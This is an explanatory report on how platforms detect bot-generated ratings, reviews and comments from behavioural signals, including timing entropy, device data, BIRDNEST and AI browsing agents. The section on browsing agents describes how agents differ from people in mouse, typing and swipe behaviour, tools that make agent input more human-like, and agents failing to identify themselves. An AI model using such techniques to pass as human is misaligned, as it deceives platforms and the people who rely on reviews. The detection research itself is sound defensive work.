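# Detecting bot-generated ratings, reviews and comments from behaviour and interaction patterns

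## What automated reviews and comments are, and what a platform can see of them

Shops, map services and social networks publish ratings, reviews and comments that people rely on when deciding what to buy or what to think. Some of these come from bots, which are accounts whose posts or ratings come mainly from software, whoever owns the account. Platforms can look for bots by examining what an account writes, and also when it acts, in what order, and towards which products or people. This behavioural evidence matters more now that software writes much as people do.

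Bot ratings have an effect because platforms combine ratings into an average. If a kettle has 20 ratings that average 3.5 stars, ten bots that each give it five stars raise the average to 4.0. *Fraud Review Detection*, a research survey by Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues (2021), cites an estimate that one more star on the review site Yelp may raise a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. Many sites also use ratings to order their search results, so a better average brings more people to the page. Reviews now reach buyers through chatbots too. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) describes a study of 804,491 AI-generated answers, carried out for the review site Trustpilot, in which Trustpilot appeared as a reference at least twice as often as the next review site.

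Bots can also lower a score. *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) describes a scam on Google Maps in which people post fake one-star reviews and then demand payment to remove them. Fake comments are usually meant to make an opinion look popular, for example by adding forty replies that agree with it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed an Iranian network that worked this way. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes one tier of "creator" personas, including fake political scientists, that posted the message and another of "amplifier" accounts that spread it.

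### Five cases

The simplest bot is a scripted account, which follows fixed instructions written by a programmer: log in, open a product page, give five stars, paste a sentence from a list, go to the next page. Ready-made tools let people automate an account without programming. Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn has been acting against outside apps that post automatically for its members.

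In an account run by a language model, a program sends each post to a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which writes a new reply and may also choose which posts to reply to. A Pakistani network that Meta removed did some of this, using AI to pick targets, produce material in several languages and generate realistic video.

A paid reviewer is a real person who posts ratings or reviews in return for money or goods. Amazon says that in 2025 it and Tripadvisor took the operators of an Italian website to court in Milan, alleging that they offered people refunds and other payments for five-star reviews. Bots and paid reviewers can come from the same supplier. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a study of this market, describes websites that coordinate "individuals or bots".

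A hijacked account belongs to a genuine user, but someone else temporarily controls it. Suppose a woman has reviewed a dozen novels since 2014 and has used the same password on another site. That site leaks the password, and someone uses it to rate sixty phone chargers from her account in one night.

The last case is the genuine user who writes with AI help, such as a hotel guest who types three rough lines in her second language and asks a chatbot to turn them into a paragraph. She stayed at the hotel and the opinion is hers. Platforms have not settled how to treat such users. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* that LinkedIn now ranks suspected AI-written comments lower instead of deleting them, and that this cut views of "slop" comments by more than 20 per cent in tests. A mild penalty makes sense where a platform may not be able to tell such a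 guest from a bot by the text alone.

"Automated", "fake" and "dishonest" are different properties, and the five cases combine them differently. A fake account is one that does not represent the person or organisation it claims to.

| Case | Automated? | Fake? | Dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted account | Yes | Often, but not if a member uses an app on her own account | Usually |
| Account run by a language model | Yes | Often | Usually |
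| Paid reviewer | No | No | Yes, if the payment is secret |
| Hijacked account | Often | Yes, while the hijacker has it | Yes |
| Genuine user with AI help | Only the wording | No | No |

Fake, automated and deceptive activity do not always overlap. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts a personal profile for a pet as a fake account, even if the owner writes every post and deceives nobody. Under British consumer law, businesses that publish reviews have had to take reasonable steps since April 2025 against reviews that conceal a commercial incentive, whether a person or a bot wrote them.

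This matters for detection because developers usually train a detector on labels for just one of the properties. A label is the recorded verdict on an account or post, such as bot or human, abusive or benign. In the best-known Yelp collection, the labels come from Yelp's own recommendation software. Shehnepoor and colleagues report that the labels for a collection of Google reviews came from human fraud workers. These labels mark suspect or dishonest reviews, so a model trained on them may be good at finding paid praise but poor at telling a script from a person. Detectors for social networks are more often trained on labels for automation, so they miss paid humans.

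### What the platform records and what outsiders get

Each tap or click sends a request from the browser or app to the platform's servers, which can log it. The log entry may include the time (often to the millisecond), the account, the IP address, the device, the action (such as a view, like, rating or comment) and its target. The platform also keeps any text the user submits. One honest hotel review can leave dozens of entries, including a search, several page views, the opening of the review form, an abandoned draft and the final submission. A long pause appears as a gap between timestamps. Visitors to the site see only the reviewer's name, the star rating, the date and the review text.

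Amazon says, in general terms, that its models use thousands of data points, including an account's relations to other accounts, its sign-in activity and its review history. It says it checks reviews before they appear in the shop and can draw on review data going back to 1995.

Academic researchers see far less than platforms do. Most of the public collections that Shehnepoor and colleagues list contain some mix of the review text, rating, date, and ID numbers for the user and item. They generally lack IP addresses, device identifiers, page views and abandoned drafts. They also contain very little data per person. The Yelp collection, for example, has 608,598 reviews by 260,277 users, or about 2.3 each, which is hardly enough to establish anyone's habits. When a collection gives the date of a review but not the time, researchers cannot tell whether two reviews arrived seconds apart.

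Outsiders can collect some data themselves. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Reviewflowz, a company that sells review-management software, tracked deleted reviews. Every morning from 11 to 24 August 2026, the company copied all the reviews, almost 4.9 million, on 9,048 business profiles in the United States and Europe. It counted a review as deleted if it was in one complete copy and missing from the next. Within a week, 1.95 per cent of new reviews had disappeared. One-star reviews and reviews by first-time posters were among the most likely to disappear.

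The method shows that a review disappeared and when, but not why, so a review that Google removed as fake looks the same as one its writer deleted. The data also leave out reviews that Google blocked before publication.

### Three kinds of signal

It helps to distinguish three kinds of evidence in these records. A content signal comes from the words, links or images of a post, such as the same sentence appearing under forty products. A behavioural signal comes from what an account does, when, in what order and towards whom, such as rating those forty products at intervals of exactly nine seconds. Account-history signals are slowly changing facts about the account, such as its age and follower count.

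Research papers often combine the last two. Shehnepoor and colleagues use "behavioral" for nearly everything drawn from a review's metadata rather than its text, including totals such as the number of reviews a user has written. The distinction matters for the hijacked account. The thief gets twelve years of respectable history along with the password, but sixty chargers in a night stand out against the owner's routine of about one novel a year.

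A detector needs these signals as numbers. One example from the survey is the negative ratio, the share of a user's ratings that are one or two stars. A user who gave one or two stars in eight of ten ratings has a ratio of 0.8. In the work the survey describes, a high ratio suggests fraud, but it is weak evidence by itself because some people only write reviews when they are angry. Detectors therefore combine many such numbers into one score per account or post.

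Detectors arrive at the score in two main ways. In supervised detection, developers give a program many labelled examples, and it learns which combinations of signals go with each label. Unsupervised detection uses no labels and looks for accounts that differ sharply from the rest, or for groups that resemble one another more than chance would explain. A supervised detector tends to find activity similar to what people have already caught, while an unsupervised one can also flag unusual people who are not bots. Trustworthy labels are scarce in this field, which is why, as Shehnepoor and colleagues note, recent studies have turned to unsupervised methods and to semi-supervised ones, which combine a few labels with a lot of unlabelled data.

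### Measuring a detector

Suppose a platform inspects 100 accounts, of which 10 are bots, and its detector flags 12.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Genuine accounts | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 accounts, 10 of which are bots, and flags 12, of which 8 are bots. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 8 of 12, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of all bots that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags, here 4 of 90, or 4.4 per cent. Those 4 accounts are also a third of all the accounts flagged. The gap between 4.4 per cent and a third depends on the base rate, the share of bots among the accounts checked, which is 10 per cent here and can be much lower in practice.

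Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a poor measure of how well a detector works. This detector gets 94 of 100 verdicts right, but one that flagged nobody would get 90 right.

All of these figures depend on the platform's threshold, the score above which it flags an account. Researchers often report AUC instead, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random bot a higher score than a random human. With 10 bots and 90 humans, for example, there are 900 bot-human pairs. If the bot has the higher score in 855 of them, the AUC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC means that the detector generally scores bots higher than humans, but how many genuine users the platform wrongly flags still depends on the threshold it picks.

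Platforms seldom publish such measures for their live systems, though Meta is a partial exception. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. These figures cover all enforcement, not just action against bots. For late 2025, Meta's integrity reports had given a more favourable figure, that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content. The two sets of figures, neither of which measures recall, are compatible because precision counts mistakes as a share of enforcement actions rather than of all content. If a platform removes 1 per cent of posts and 9 per cent of those removals are wrong, it has wrongly removed 0.09 per cent of all posts.

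### How much the platforms catch

Trustpilot publishes some of the clearest totals among review sites, though they are the company's own counts. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports that the company removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024. The 2025 figure was 11 per cent of the 70 million reviews submitted that year. Business Quarter notes that Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the finding and plans to appeal.

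Amazon blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. For 2025, the company reports only "hundreds of millions". Google blocked or removed over 292 million policy-violating reviews on Maps in 2025, published more than a billion, and restricted posting from over 782,000 accounts. For every seven reviews it published, Google blocked or removed about two. The Reviewflowz figure of 1.95 per cent covers a different period and a limited set of businesses, but it is so much lower that Google probably stops most bad reviews before outsiders can see them.

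Social networks mostly report the number of accounts they act against. Meta (2026) told a committee of the British Parliament that Facebook acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Hutchinson (2026) reports that TikTok's American service removed 14.6 million fake accounts between April and June 2026 and blocked another 64.8 million spam accounts from being created. In a disclosure under European Union rules, LinkedIn reported detecting 46 per cent more inauthentic activity in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year. According to the vendor Fraud Blocker's copy of LinkedIn's worldwide totals, LinkedIn stopped 61.2 million fake accounts at registration in the first half of 2025 and restricted another 22.2 million before any member complained.

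These numbers are not directly comparable. LinkedIn's total includes blocked registrations, while Meta's excludes the millions of attempts it blocks each day. Google's covers every kind of policy violation. None of the companies gives a separate figure for automation, so the same total can include both bots and paid reviewers.

Removal totals also cover only what a platform caught. A rise can mean more abuse or better detection, as Hutchinson points out about TikTok, and LinkedIn's 46 per cent could mean either too. The totals fluctuate widely. Facebook's quarterly count fell from 1.4 billion at the end of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.1 billion by the end of the year. The totals are not a strict minimum for the amount of abuse either, because each will include some genuine users whom the platform removed by mistake.

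The percentages beside the totals are even easier to misread. Meta says that its systems found 99.9 per cent of those 1.1 billion accounts before any user reported them. At Trustpilot, automated detection accounted for 91 per cent of the reviews removed, a figure that leaves out fake reviews nobody noticed. NewsIreland.EU describes the automated systems as "catching more than 90 percent of the fake feedback", which would be recall, the share of all fake reviews that were caught.

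To learn how many fake accounts remain, a platform has to estimate how common they are among active accounts. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4 per cent of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and about 5 per cent in the fourth. Between those quarters, the number of fake accounts Meta acted against rose from 692 million to 1.1 billion.

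## Signals within one visit: requests, clicks, typing and devices

Suppose a customer spends six minutes on a shop's website, where she finds the kettle she bought last month, reads a few reviews and writes her own. The shop can log her requests and run a script on the page that records how she moves the mouse and types. A bot that posts a review goes through some of the same steps, but usually faster and without a person moving the mouse.

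### Requests and pages

A visitor's first request gives the platform their network address, or IP address. Many bots run on rented servers in data centres, whose addresses a platform can recognise, and one operator may send hundreds of accounts through a single address. But a university or a mobile network can also put thousands of real people behind one address, and a customer who uses a VPN, a privacy service that hides their location, may appear to be connecting from a data centre.

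A browser sends headers, which are lines of text giving details such as its name, version and preferred languages. Simple scripts often leave out some of these details or send ones that contradict each other. Some privacy tools also alter them on purpose.

The pace of requests is the next signal. A browser fetches a page and its images in a burst, then pauses while the person reads. A script can skip the images and request the next page at once, or send a rating without opening the product page. Genuine customers sometimes skip the product page too, for instance by following an emailed link straight to the review form.

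In 2018, Xu, Li and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Web Bot Traffic in a Large E-commerce Marketplace*, measured such differences on Taobao and Tmall, two shopping sites owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. They had no list of known bots, so they started from an oddity in the 2015 traffic. Logged-out visits fell overall that year, but those that came through the sites' own search engine rose sharply.

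To find the addresses responsible, the researchers examined one feature at a time, such as how often a search led to a click. They assumed that the feature's values, on a logarithmic scale, came from two overlapping bell curves, one for normal traffic and one for suspicious traffic. An algorithm started with rough estimates of the two curves, calculated how likely each address was to belong to each, refitted the curves, and repeated these steps until the curves stopped changing. Addresses that scored above a threshold were labelled suspicious. Experts set the threshold by hand so that search traffic followed the overall trend again once those addresses were removed.

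The researchers then trained a decision tree on these labels to get readable rules. One published rule flags an address if all of the following hold:

- over 90 per cent of its visits are not logged in;
- it rarely clicks on suggested searches;
- over 70 per cent of its requests do not name the page they came from;
- it has viewed more than 50 pages of search results, nearly all for different searches.

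Alibaba keeps its real thresholds secret, so these numbers are only illustrative. The rules had a precision of 95.4 per cent and a recall of 92 per cent, but the labels used to test them came partly from the curve-fitting step. Both scores therefore partly measure how well the rules agreed with that step.

The team went on to compare a month of activity from 99,140 bot addresses with that of 97,109 logged-in users.

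| | Bot address (desktop) | User on desktop | User on phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per active day | 421 | 12 | 42 |
| Clicks per active day | 166 | 13 | 23 |
| Different items opened per day | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Median gap between searches | 1.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 9.2 minutes |

Bot addresses made roughly ten times as many searches and clicks as users did, depending on whether the users were on phones or desktops, but did not open many more distinct items. A bot address clicked 166 times a day on 13 items, or about a dozen times per item, which Xu and colleagues think was probably to monitor changes. The average bot address was active for only 1.7 days in the month but used 401 cookie identities, compared with 3.3 for a user.

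Some of the tenfold difference comes from the method, because the rules select addresses with many searches and the table compares an address, which several bots may share, with a single person. Some apparently robotic habits were also common among people. Among clicks that did not follow a search, 97 per cent from bot addresses went directly to an item's web address, but so did 54 per cent from genuine users, perhaps because many of them bookmark products.

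These bots mostly collected information and did not log in. A bot that posts reviews has to log in and needs to load only a few pages, so a limit on request volume could easily miss it.

### Cursor, keys and touch

Once the customer reaches the review form, the page's script can record finer detail, such as cursor movement. She moves the cursor along a slightly curved path, speeding up and then slowing down near the button, and the browser reports dozens of positions on the way. A simple bot triggers the button directly, so the log contains a click with no movement before it.

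A script on the page records when the user presses and releases each key, then calculates how long they hold each key and how long they wait before pressing the next. When a person types, both times vary from letter to letter, and fast typists often press one key before releasing the last. A simple bot inserts the whole review at once or types at a fixed rate.

Plenty of genuine users leave equally strange records. Someone who drafts a review in a notes app pastes it in all at once, and dictation has much the same effect. A blind customer may use a screen reader and keyboard and never touch a mouse. Privacy settings can remove the evidence altogether. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by people who answer online surveys, recorded no mouse movements from participants who had fully disabled JavaScript, the language that such recording scripts use.

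A phone's screen reports the finger's position many times a second, so a swipe produces many reports and a tap very few. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) counts any action with fewer than five reports as a tap, and lists the point where the finger lands and the force of its first movement among the informative features. In *SwipeGen*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) describe the swipes of current AI agents as simple and predictable, while people vary the path, speed and timing. Their tool generates more human-like swipes, which made agents up to 2.46 times as successful at swiping tasks. Developers therefore have a reason to make agents swipe like people even if they don't want to evade detection, and swipes may become less useful for detecting bots as they do so.

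### The device

A website can usually learn a device's type, screen size and operating system. Many accounts sharing one device is suspicious, though a family may share a tablet and many people may use the same library computer. Device details can also leak. *The art and craft of fraudulent app promotion in google play* reports a flaw in Google's site that let researchers infer which phone models people had used to post more than 198 million app reviews.

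In *RacketStore* (2021), Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues examined phones much more closely, with their owners' consent. They recruited paid reviewers from Facebook groups that sell installations and reviews of Android apps, and ordinary users through Instagram advertisements. Most participants in both groups were in Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. Participants installed an app that recorded the app on screen every five seconds and the accounts on the phone every two minutes. They received a dollar for installing it and 20 cents for each day they kept it. The study covered 580 phones belonging to paid reviewers and 223 to ordinary users.

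Paid reviewers and ordinary users had similar numbers of apps on their phones, but the paid reviewers' phones held an average of 29 Gmail accounts, while no ordinary phone held more than ten. The accounts on a paid reviewer's phone had posted an average of 209 reviews, compared with two for an ordinary phone. Paid reviewers posted a third of their reviews within a day of installing the app. Their median wait was 5 days, compared with 22 for ordinary users, though the figure for ordinary users is based on only 35 reviews.

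Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on the 178 paid reviewers' phones and 88 ordinary phones with at least two days of data. It identified paid reviewers' phones with a precision of 96.8 per cent, a recall of 93.8 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1.4 per cent. With so few ordinary phones, one more false positive would raise the false-positive rate by about a percentage point. Paid reviewers owned two thirds of the phones in this test. If they owned 1 per cent, precision would fall to about 40 per cent at the same recall and false-positive rate.

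The paid reviewers were human, so their taps and typing would probably have looked normal. About 69 per cent of their phones also showed signs of personal use, such as opening a train-ticket app at similar times over several days. An ordinary website could not collect most of this evidence. The researchers suggest that Google build the classifier into its Play Store app and run it on the phone, so that private data need not leave the device.

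### Agents that operate a browser

An AI browsing agent is a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser. The model receives the page's code or a screenshot and chooses the next step, then the program clicks or types. Because the agent uses a real browser, it loads pages and runs their scripts much as a customer's browser does, and many of the checks that catch simple bots no longer work. Its clicks and typing still differ from a person's.

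In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven agents 1,000 times each on a test website and asked 56 undergraduates to do the same tasks, which were booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. The students moved the mouse continuously, while the agents' cursors jumped straight to the point of each click. Most agents also scrolled in sudden jumps. Their typing varied by product. Browser Use left about 5 milliseconds between keys, far less than any person. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser's reported operating system was macOS, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Deleting text was a poor sign that a user was human, since one agent, Skyvern, repeatedly typed an answer, erased it and typed another.

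A classifier trained on this behaviour identified each agent, and the humans, almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1) of 0.999. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a task missing from its training data, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser and device details raised it above 0.93. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers the score, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the classifier mistook many students for agents. The free bot controls from Cloudflare, a website security company, fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot.

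Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, compared 30 runs of each of six agents with visits by 30 people. Mouse, keyboard and page behaviour separated all the agents and the people without error. Request timing alone gave 86 per cent accuracy in a test that also included three conventional web crawlers, and it was worst at recognising people. After the first three requests of a visit, all the signals together gave an F1 score of just over 0.6. The participants used the researchers' laptop, so the browser and network signals may partly have identified that machine rather than human visitors in general.

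The two studies also differ on ChatGPT's agent, which pasted text in the first but typed character by character in Kang and colleagues' study. An agent's behaviour can evidently change with its version or the task, so a detector that relies on such behaviour will need frequent retraining.

Older detectors can also miss AI agents, because their developers trained them to choose only between "human" and "bot". In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested four such detectors on 1,025 visits by an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. Three classified between 30 and 39 per cent of the visits as human, and the fourth detected every visit. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category and retrained, their detectors missed none, even when the agent replayed cursor paths recorded from real people.

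The replay failed because Playwright, the software that controlled the browser, did not produce the full stream of movement and wheel signals that a physical mouse does. Choudhary and colleagues were therefore detecting the control software more than the language model, and they expect that agents that send input through the computer's operating system would avoid detection. Their human data came from people using a mouse to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to check for humans, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the detector would flag a customer who uses only a keyboard.

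### When the agent works for a customer

A customer might tell his software agent to reorder water filters and leave a four-star review saying that the filter is good but the lid is loose. If the agent clicks without moving the mouse and enters the text instantly, a detector would be right to classify the visit as automated, but the review would still describe a real purchase and give the customer's own opinion.

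For years, shops could reasonably treat automation as a sign of abuse because few customers had software that could shop for them. American courts are now considering whether a shop may block such software. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that in August 2026 an appeals court lifted an order that had stopped the AI company Perplexity's agent from buying things on Amazon for its users. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law. The judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September. The order was preliminary and concerned shopping, so the decision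 does not settle whether a platform must accept reviews that agents post.

Platforms could ask agents to identify themselves. Web Bot Auth, an emerging system, lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically, but it is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as examples that do not take part. Agents in *A Penny for Your Prompts* did not consistently identify themselves even when the survey asked which AI tools the respondent had used. For undeclared agents, a separate "agent" category gives a shop more choices than blocking or ignoring them. The shop could, for example, let the agent buy the filters but ask the customer to confirm the review himself, perhaps with a liveness check that shows a person is present.

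## Timing and rating patterns of a single account or product

A bot that goes unnoticed in a single visit may still stand out over weeks or months, because its posts come too regularly or its ratings are nearly all alike. Checking for this requires only the times and star ratings of its posts, which people outside the platform can often collect.

### How people space their posts

People tend to post in bursts. A woman waiting for a train might leave five comments in ten minutes, then nothing until the evening. Costa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015), in *RSC*, studied the gaps between one post and the same user's next, using about 36 million posts by 21,198 users of the discussion site Reddit and 6,790 users of Twitter (now X). They found four patterns:

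- Most gaps are short, but a few last for days or weeks. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.
- Gaps cluster around two lengths, which on Twitter were about a minute and about three hours.
- Some lengths, such as 24 and 48 hours, are unusually common, because people sleep every night.
- A short gap tends to follow a short one, and a long gap a long one.

Researchers disagree about what causes the heavy tail. *Understanding the Heavy Tailed Dynamics in Human Behavior* (2015) describes two explanations. One is that people deal with urgent tasks first, so other tasks can wait a very long time. The other is that the tail appears only when researchers pool many people's data and ignore each person's daily rhythms and bursts of activity. If the second is right, the pooled curve may describe few individuals well, making it a poor standard for judging a single account.

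The time of day and day of the week also help distinguish bots from people. *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2012) found that people posted more on weekdays and during the day, while bots posted about equally every day, with a small dip late at night. But some bot software has a setting that limits posting to certain hours.

### Measuring regularity with entropy

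Entropy measures how varied an account's gaps are. An analyst sorts the gaps into bins, such as under a minute or one to ten minutes, and works out the share p of the gaps that falls into each bin. The entropy, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

An account that posts every 60 minutes has all its gaps in one bin, so p = 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, its entropy is 0 bits. If another account's gaps fall evenly into four bins, each bin has p = 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, for a total of 2 bits.

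The entropy of the gaps between posts depends on the width of the bins. Suppose the gaps between a bot's posts vary evenly between 55 and 65 minutes. A bin that runs from 45 to 90 minutes holds them all, so the entropy is 0. With a separate bin for each minute, the same gaps fill 11 bins and the entropy is about 3.5 bits.

The formula also ignores the order of the gaps. A bot that strictly alternates between gaps of ten minutes and three hours has an entropy of 1 bit, as does a person whose gaps are an even, random mix of the two. Chu and colleagues therefore used conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next gap is given the previous ones. In the simplest case, it is the entropy of pairs of consecutive gaps minus the entropy of single gaps. The alternating bot produces only two kinds of pair, equally often, so its conditional entropy is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The person produces four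 kinds equally often, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Longer runs of gaps can reveal more complicated routines, but in a short record most long runs occur only once, which makes any account look predictable. Chu and colleagues corrected for this.

They tested the measure on 6,000 Twitter accounts that they had labelled by hand, divided equally among people, bots and "cyborgs", their word for accounts that a person and a program share. Entropy alone put 82.8 per cent of accounts in the right group, more than any other single signal, and all the signals together put 96 per cent in the right group. However, the researchers had used very automated posting as one sign of a bot when labelling the accounts, so the labels partly reflect timing too. Tavares and Faisal (2013) also sorted Twitter accounts by timing alone in *Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication Enable Distinction between Human,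 Corporate and Robot*. According to Discover's *Statistics catch Twitter bots in the act*, they were right 75.8 per cent of the time with three categories and 84.6 per cent with two.

Low entropy suggests that an account posts on a timer, but many harmless accounts do that too, including news feeds and weather services. In *Entropy-based Classification of 'Retweeting' Activity on Twitter*, Ghosh, Surachawala and Lerman (2011) measured the gaps between successive tweets of the same link and found low entropy for both an advertisement and news stories. About 28 per cent of the gaps for the advertisement, which was Japanese, were exactly 604 seconds. Some stories from the technology magazine TechCrunch had low entropy because many people used the Twitterfeed service to post them automatically. Regular timing is more suspicious on a review site, where few people have a reason to schedule their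 ratings.

A bot can also pass the test by posting irregularly. If a program picks each wait at random from a wide range, its gaps can easily have an entropy of 2 bits or more. Chu and colleagues note that a bot must post much less often to imitate human timing. They also ran the entropy test only on accounts with more than 100 tweets, and few reviewers write close to that many reviews.

### Comparing an account with a simulated person

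Random waits can still look unlike a person's. If a program picks each wait independently, a short gap is as likely after a long gap as after a short one, and if it runs all night, its gaps show no sign of sleep. Costa and colleagues built a model, Rest-Sleep-and-Comment, that reproduces the four patterns they had found, then looked for accounts that did not fit it.

The model simulates a user who is active, resting or asleep. An active user waits a short time, posts with a certain probability, and then stays active or starts to rest. A resting user waits longer and does not post. If bedtime passes while the user is resting, the user sleeps until a fixed waking time.

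Apart from sleep, each wait in the model is random, with an average equal to a base time plus a fraction, ρ, of the previous wait. Short waits therefore tend to follow short ones. If ρ is 0.5 and the base time is 20 minutes, the average wait is 80 minutes after a two-hour wait and 25 minutes after a ten-minute one.

To check an account, the researchers fit the model to the posting times of all users and generate as many artificial posts as the account has real ones. They sort the gaps between posts in each set into bins and add up the differences between the bin counts. Suppose an account has 100 gaps, all in one bin, while the artificial posts have 40 gaps in that bin and 30, 20 and 10 in three others. The total difference is 60 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 120, out of a possible 200. The researchers train a simple classifier on labelled accounts to determine how large a difference indicates a bot.

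| | Bots among labelled accounts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 64 of 1,417 | over 94% | over 70% |
| Reddit | 37 of 2,000 | over 96% | over 47% |

Such high precision is impressive when so few of the accounts are bots. But it came with lower recall, as the detector missed about half the bots on Reddit at this setting. That recall figure is based on only 18 or 19 bots, because Costa and colleagues kept half of the accounts for testing. The method also compares everyone with one typical user, and a nurse who works nights might not fit that pattern well.

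### BIRDNEST: ratings and gaps together

Rest-Sleep-and-Comment uses only the times of posts. *BIRDNEST* (Hooi, Shah and colleagues, 2015) combines times with star ratings and allows for the many accounts that have little data. In the paper's example, Alice has rated four products and Bob has rated 50, all with five stars. Carol has given about 300 ratings, with a fairly typical mix of stars. Bob should look the most suspicious, because Alice may simply have liked the first four things she bought.

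BIRDNEST first builds two histograms for each account. One counts the account's ratings at each star level, and the other counts the gaps between consecutive ratings in about 20 bins, with wider bins for longer gaps. An account that rates many products within minutes has a tall bar at the short end of the second histogram, while one that rates a product every hour has a tall bar at the bin containing one hour.

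The next step is to learn how users normally behave, without labels. The model divides users into several types, each with its own typical pair of histograms, and allows individuals to differ somewhat from their type. A program assigns each account to the type that fits it best, re-estimates the types, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

The model then estimates each user's long-run habits by combining their ratings with what is normal for their type. In effect, it gives each user some imaginary ratings to start with. Suppose Alice and Bob belong to a type that gets ten, five of them five-star. Alice's four real ratings are all five-star, which brings her to 9 out of 14, so the model estimates that she will give five stars 64 per cent of the time in the long run. Bob's 50 are also all five-star, which brings him to 55 out of 60, or 92 per cent. Alice's estimate is also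 much less certain than Bob's. Updating a starting belief as data arrive is called a Bayesian approach.

Finally, BIRDNEST scores how surprising the account is. The surprise of a rating pattern p is −log F(p), where F(p) is how likely that pattern is among users in general, so rarer patterns score higher. Because a user's true pattern is uncertain, BIRDNEST averages the surprise over all the patterns that user might have, giving more weight to the more likely ones. It does the same for the gaps. It then divides each average by its standard deviation across all users, so that neither counts for too much, and adds the results.

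An ordinary significance test would wrongly flag Carol, because with enough ratings even a harmless difference of a tenth of a star from other people's average becomes statistically significant. Hooi and colleagues picked three real users of Flipkart, an Indian online shop, whose records resembled those of Alice, Bob and Carol. Out of 1.1 million users, BIRDNEST ranked Alice's counterpart about 189,000th for suspicion, Bob's about 800th and Carol's about 10,000th. The researchers describe Carol's counterpart as unsuspicious, but a shop that acted on the top 1 per cent of the ranking would include that user.

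The researchers gave the 250 most suspicious accounts to Flipkart, whose experts found that 211 of them (84 per cent) were fraudulent, including all of the 50 ranked most suspicious. Most of the fraudulent accounts either gave four or five stars to many products from one seller or gave one or two stars to another seller's products. This is strong evidence that the top of the list is reliable. But the experts did not check accounts further down, so the test does not measure recall, and they did not judge whether the accounts were automated.

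Hooi and colleagues also ran BIRDNEST on reviews from an unnamed app store. The most suspicious user posted 27 five-star reviews of the same app in less than a week. The reviews were almost identical and advertised a code that typically earns its owner a reward when new users enter it. The ten most suspicious accounts all advertised codes like this. BIRDNEST does not use the text of reviews, so the text is independent evidence that these accounts were abusive, though not that they were bots.

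### Sudden changes in a product's ratings

Many accounts post only one review, so they have no gaps between reviews to measure. In the app-store data, 966,000 users wrote 1.1 million reviews, or little more than one each. But the 15,094 apps had an average of about 73 reviews each, enough to show a pattern. In *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals*, Ye, Kumar and Akoglu (2016) used the same data and a collection from Flipkart to look for sudden changes in a product's reviews. They divided each product's history into one-week windows and calculated nine signals for each window.

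| Signal | Suspicious change |
|---|---|
| Average of all ratings so far | Rise or fall |
| Number of reviews | Rise |
| Number of four- and five-star reviews | Rise |
| Number of one- and two-star reviews | Rise |
| Entropy of the week's star ratings | Fall |
| Share of reviewers who only ever post one review | Rise |
| Share of reviewers posting their first review | Rise |
| How new the reviewers' accounts are | Rise |
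| Entropy of the gaps between the product's reviews | Fall |

Suppose a kettle has 200 reviews that average 3.5 stars and normally gets five new ones a week. One week it gets 50, all with five stars. The weekly count rises by 45, the overall average rises from 3.5 to 3.8, and the entropy of the week's ratings is 0.

Ye and colleagues scored rises in the number of reviews by forecasting each week's count from a weighted sum of the previous weeks' counts. The score depends on how far the real count is from the forecast. For the kettle, the forecast might be 5 and the error 45, compared with 2 or 3 in a normal week. For the overall average, they used a cumulative sum, which adds up departures from the expected level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, so it can detect a slow drift as well as a jump.

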